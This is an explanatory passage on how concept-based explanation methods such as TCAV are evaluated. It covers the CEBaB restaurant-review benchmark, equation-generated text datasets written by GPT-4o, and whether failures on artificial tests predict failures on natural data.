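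### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

In text, people can make the changes themselves. *CEBaB* (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that only one aspect changed: the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five other people labelled each aspect of every text as positive, negative or not mentioned, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars. In 99% of cases, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the goal of the edit.

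The finished collection has 15,089 texts. Comparing a classifier's outputs on a review and its rewritten version measures the effect of the change. For example, when the food went from bad to good, a BERT classifier's predicted rating rose by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings. For the same change in service, the classifier's rating rose by 1.42 stars, while human ratings rose by only 0.98. The classifier therefore relied on service more than the human ratings would suggest.

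The measured effects contain some noise. In 176 cases, the collection has two rewrites of the same review made with the same goal. The star ratings in most of these pairs differed by at most one star, which is small for an average over many reviews but large for a single review.

An explanation method has to predict how the classifier's probabilities will change, and its error is the average distance between the predicted and measured changes. *CEBaB* uses several distances because a prediction can be wrong in direction or in size. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of "negative" and "positive" by −0.6 and +0.6. A prediction of −0.1 and +0.1 has a direction error of 0 and a size error of 0.71, and its overall distance from the measured change is 0.71. A prediction of +0.6 and −0.6 has a direction error of 2, the largest possible, and a size error of 0, and its overall distance is 1.70.

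The standard of comparison was a very simple matching method. To predict the effect of making the food bad, it looks for another real review with bad food and the same labels for the other aspects, and subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from its output for the match. These are the errors for the BERT classifier of star ratings, where lower is better:

| Method | Direction | Size | Overall |
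|---|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Conditional difference | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Linear model of the classifier's output | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Removing the concept from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| TCAV, raw sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Shapley values of CAVs | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

TCAV predicted the direction of the effects no better than chance, but the way it was adapted made this almost inevitable. The researchers trained the food CAV to separate reviews that mention food from reviews that don't, whether the food was good or bad, so the resulting sensitivity is the same whether an edit improves the food or makes it worse. If a prediction has a direction error of 0.7 for one change, it has an error of 1.3 for the reverse change, and the two average to 1. Training the CAV to separate good food from bad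 would have made the test fairer.

TCAV's overall error is also close to its size error. The two errors would be equal for a method that always predicted no change, so TCAV's predictions were probably close to zero. Rescaling the sensitivities might have reduced the size error, but it could not have corrected the direction.

Matching also had the advantage of using the direction of the edit and a separate classifier's labels for all four aspects, neither of which TCAV used. The results show that a simple method with this information predicts individual effects better than this form of TCAV. They are weaker evidence about whether a TCAV score could rank food above noise for a whole class of reviews.

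### Texts written from known equations

A more recent benchmark replaces the human editors with explicit rules. Toker and colleagues wrote equations for how concepts depend on one another and had GPT-4o, a language model, turn the resulting values into texts. Their three datasets contain interviews with nurses who may face violence at work, forum posts by people describing symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants.

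One equation for the nurses determines the department:

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

The program rounds the result to a whole number from 0 to 3, where 1 is intensive care and 2 is psychiatry. For example, a male nurse with gender coded as 1, race coded as 0 and a noise term of 0.7 has a sum of 1.6, so he works in psychiatry. To create his counterpart, the program changes gender to 0 and keeps the noise term. The sum is now 1.1, so she works in intensive care. GPT-4o then writes both interviews using the same outline and background facts, with random sampling turned off. The difference in a classifier's output between the two interviews is the measured effect of gender.

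This effect includes the change of department, so gender has an effect in this dataset even if the classifier uses only the department. That is correct for the total effect, but it depends on equations the researchers chose. An explanation that accurately said that the classifier ignores the nurse's gender would receive a lower score.

The texts also don't always convey the intended concept values. When people checked them, 94% of the values were present or could be inferred, but only 85% in the personal statements. In the remaining cases, changing a value might not change what the reader learns.

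Toker and colleagues tested five models and eight explanation methods. They did not test the sign-based TCAV score, but they did include Shapley values calculated from CAVs. For each concept, they calculated its average effect over many texts and checked how often each method put pairs of concepts in the right order. The table gives the averages for the three models they had trained on the task:

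| Dataset | Shapley values of CAVs | Best matching method |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Symptoms | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Personal statements | 0.46 | 0.85 |

A random ranking would score 0.5 on average, so the CAV-based method was no better than chance. With only seven or eight concepts to rank, scores a little below 0.5 don't show that it was worse than chance.

The best matching method finds similar texts by comparing the activations of a DeBERTa network trained on the same task. It did especially well on the tested model that was also a DeBERTa network, with a perfect ranking in the violence dataset. On the other models, whose activations may be less similar to those of the matching network, it still usually did much better than the CAV-based method.

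Some explanations use a language model to rewrite the text and then measure the change in output. In earlier work, these methods beat matching on the restaurant reviews. The most surprising result is that they did worse than matching on the new datasets. Toker and colleagues explain that people and language models edit reviews in similar ways, so a method could do well on the reviews by imitating human editors.

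That is plausible, but the language model may also have been at a disadvantage because its prompt left out the equations. The prompt named the concepts that depend on the changed one, but the model had no rule for when a change of gender should move a nurse to another department. The matching method was not given the equations either, but it chose its matches from texts that followed them. Some of the gap may therefore come from a difference in information about the artificial world rather than about the classifier.

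### Does an easy test predict a hard one?

People who test explanations on artificial data often reason that if a method fails when the concept is clear and the right answer is known, it will probably fail on photographs or ordinary texts, where the task is harder. A method that passes may still fail there. Hesse and colleagues similarly argue that artificial images are useful as long as explanation methods have trouble with them, and recommend testing on natural images as well.

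Whether a failure carries over to realistic data depends on its cause. TCAV gives extreme scores to unused colours because the CAV has small errors and the score counts signs. Neither cause is specific to coloured bars, and as expected, Schrouff and colleagues found the same extreme scores for irrelevant objects and scenes in photographs.

Other failures come from the set-up. A food CAV that doesn't distinguish good food from bad can't predict the direction of a change, but an analyst could easily train a better one. Poor rankings of bird parts may mean little if the network could still identify the bird with any single part missing. A failure from testing the last layer may disappear if the analyst tests an earlier one. In such cases, a failure on the easy test predicts a failure on the hard one only if the analyst makes the same choices in both.

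Networks may also encode planted cues differently from natural ones. A printed tag looks much the same in every picture and may predict the label perfectly, so a network could encode it in a few activations, whereas irregular blood vessels vary a great deal and resemble regular ones. If the planted cue has a cleaner direction, the artificial test is easier than the natural one, and failing it is more worrying. But a strong planted cue could also dominate the activations, so that a slight imbalance in the examples for any other concept tilts its CAV towards the cue. That would make the artificial test harder in that respect, and a method that failed it might still work on photographs.

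There is little direct evidence on which is more common. CAVs from photographs and from generated pictures are only moderately similar, so the source of the examples matters, but this result does not compare planted and natural cues within one network. When Hesse and colleagues gave their birds more realistic backgrounds and textures, the results hardly changed, because the networks learned to ignore the additions. That is mildly reassuring about the scenery, but the birds' parts were still artificial.

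The other half of the argument, that passing guarantees little, has better support. The language-model rewrites did well on restaurant reviews but poorly on longer texts with more concepts. The ranking of the explanation methods changed between network architectures, even on the same bird images.

Passing a test is stronger evidence that a concept score is reliable when the test includes the difficulties an analyst will face. A score that stays neutral for a concept the network doesn't use in balanced data may not stay neutral when the concept is correlated with the label, as it often is in photographs. To check whether results from planted cues carry over to natural concepts, researchers could test one of each in the same network, choosing a natural concept they can change cleanly, such as the colour of a car. If the score's errors were similar for both, results from planted cues would be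 easier to trust.
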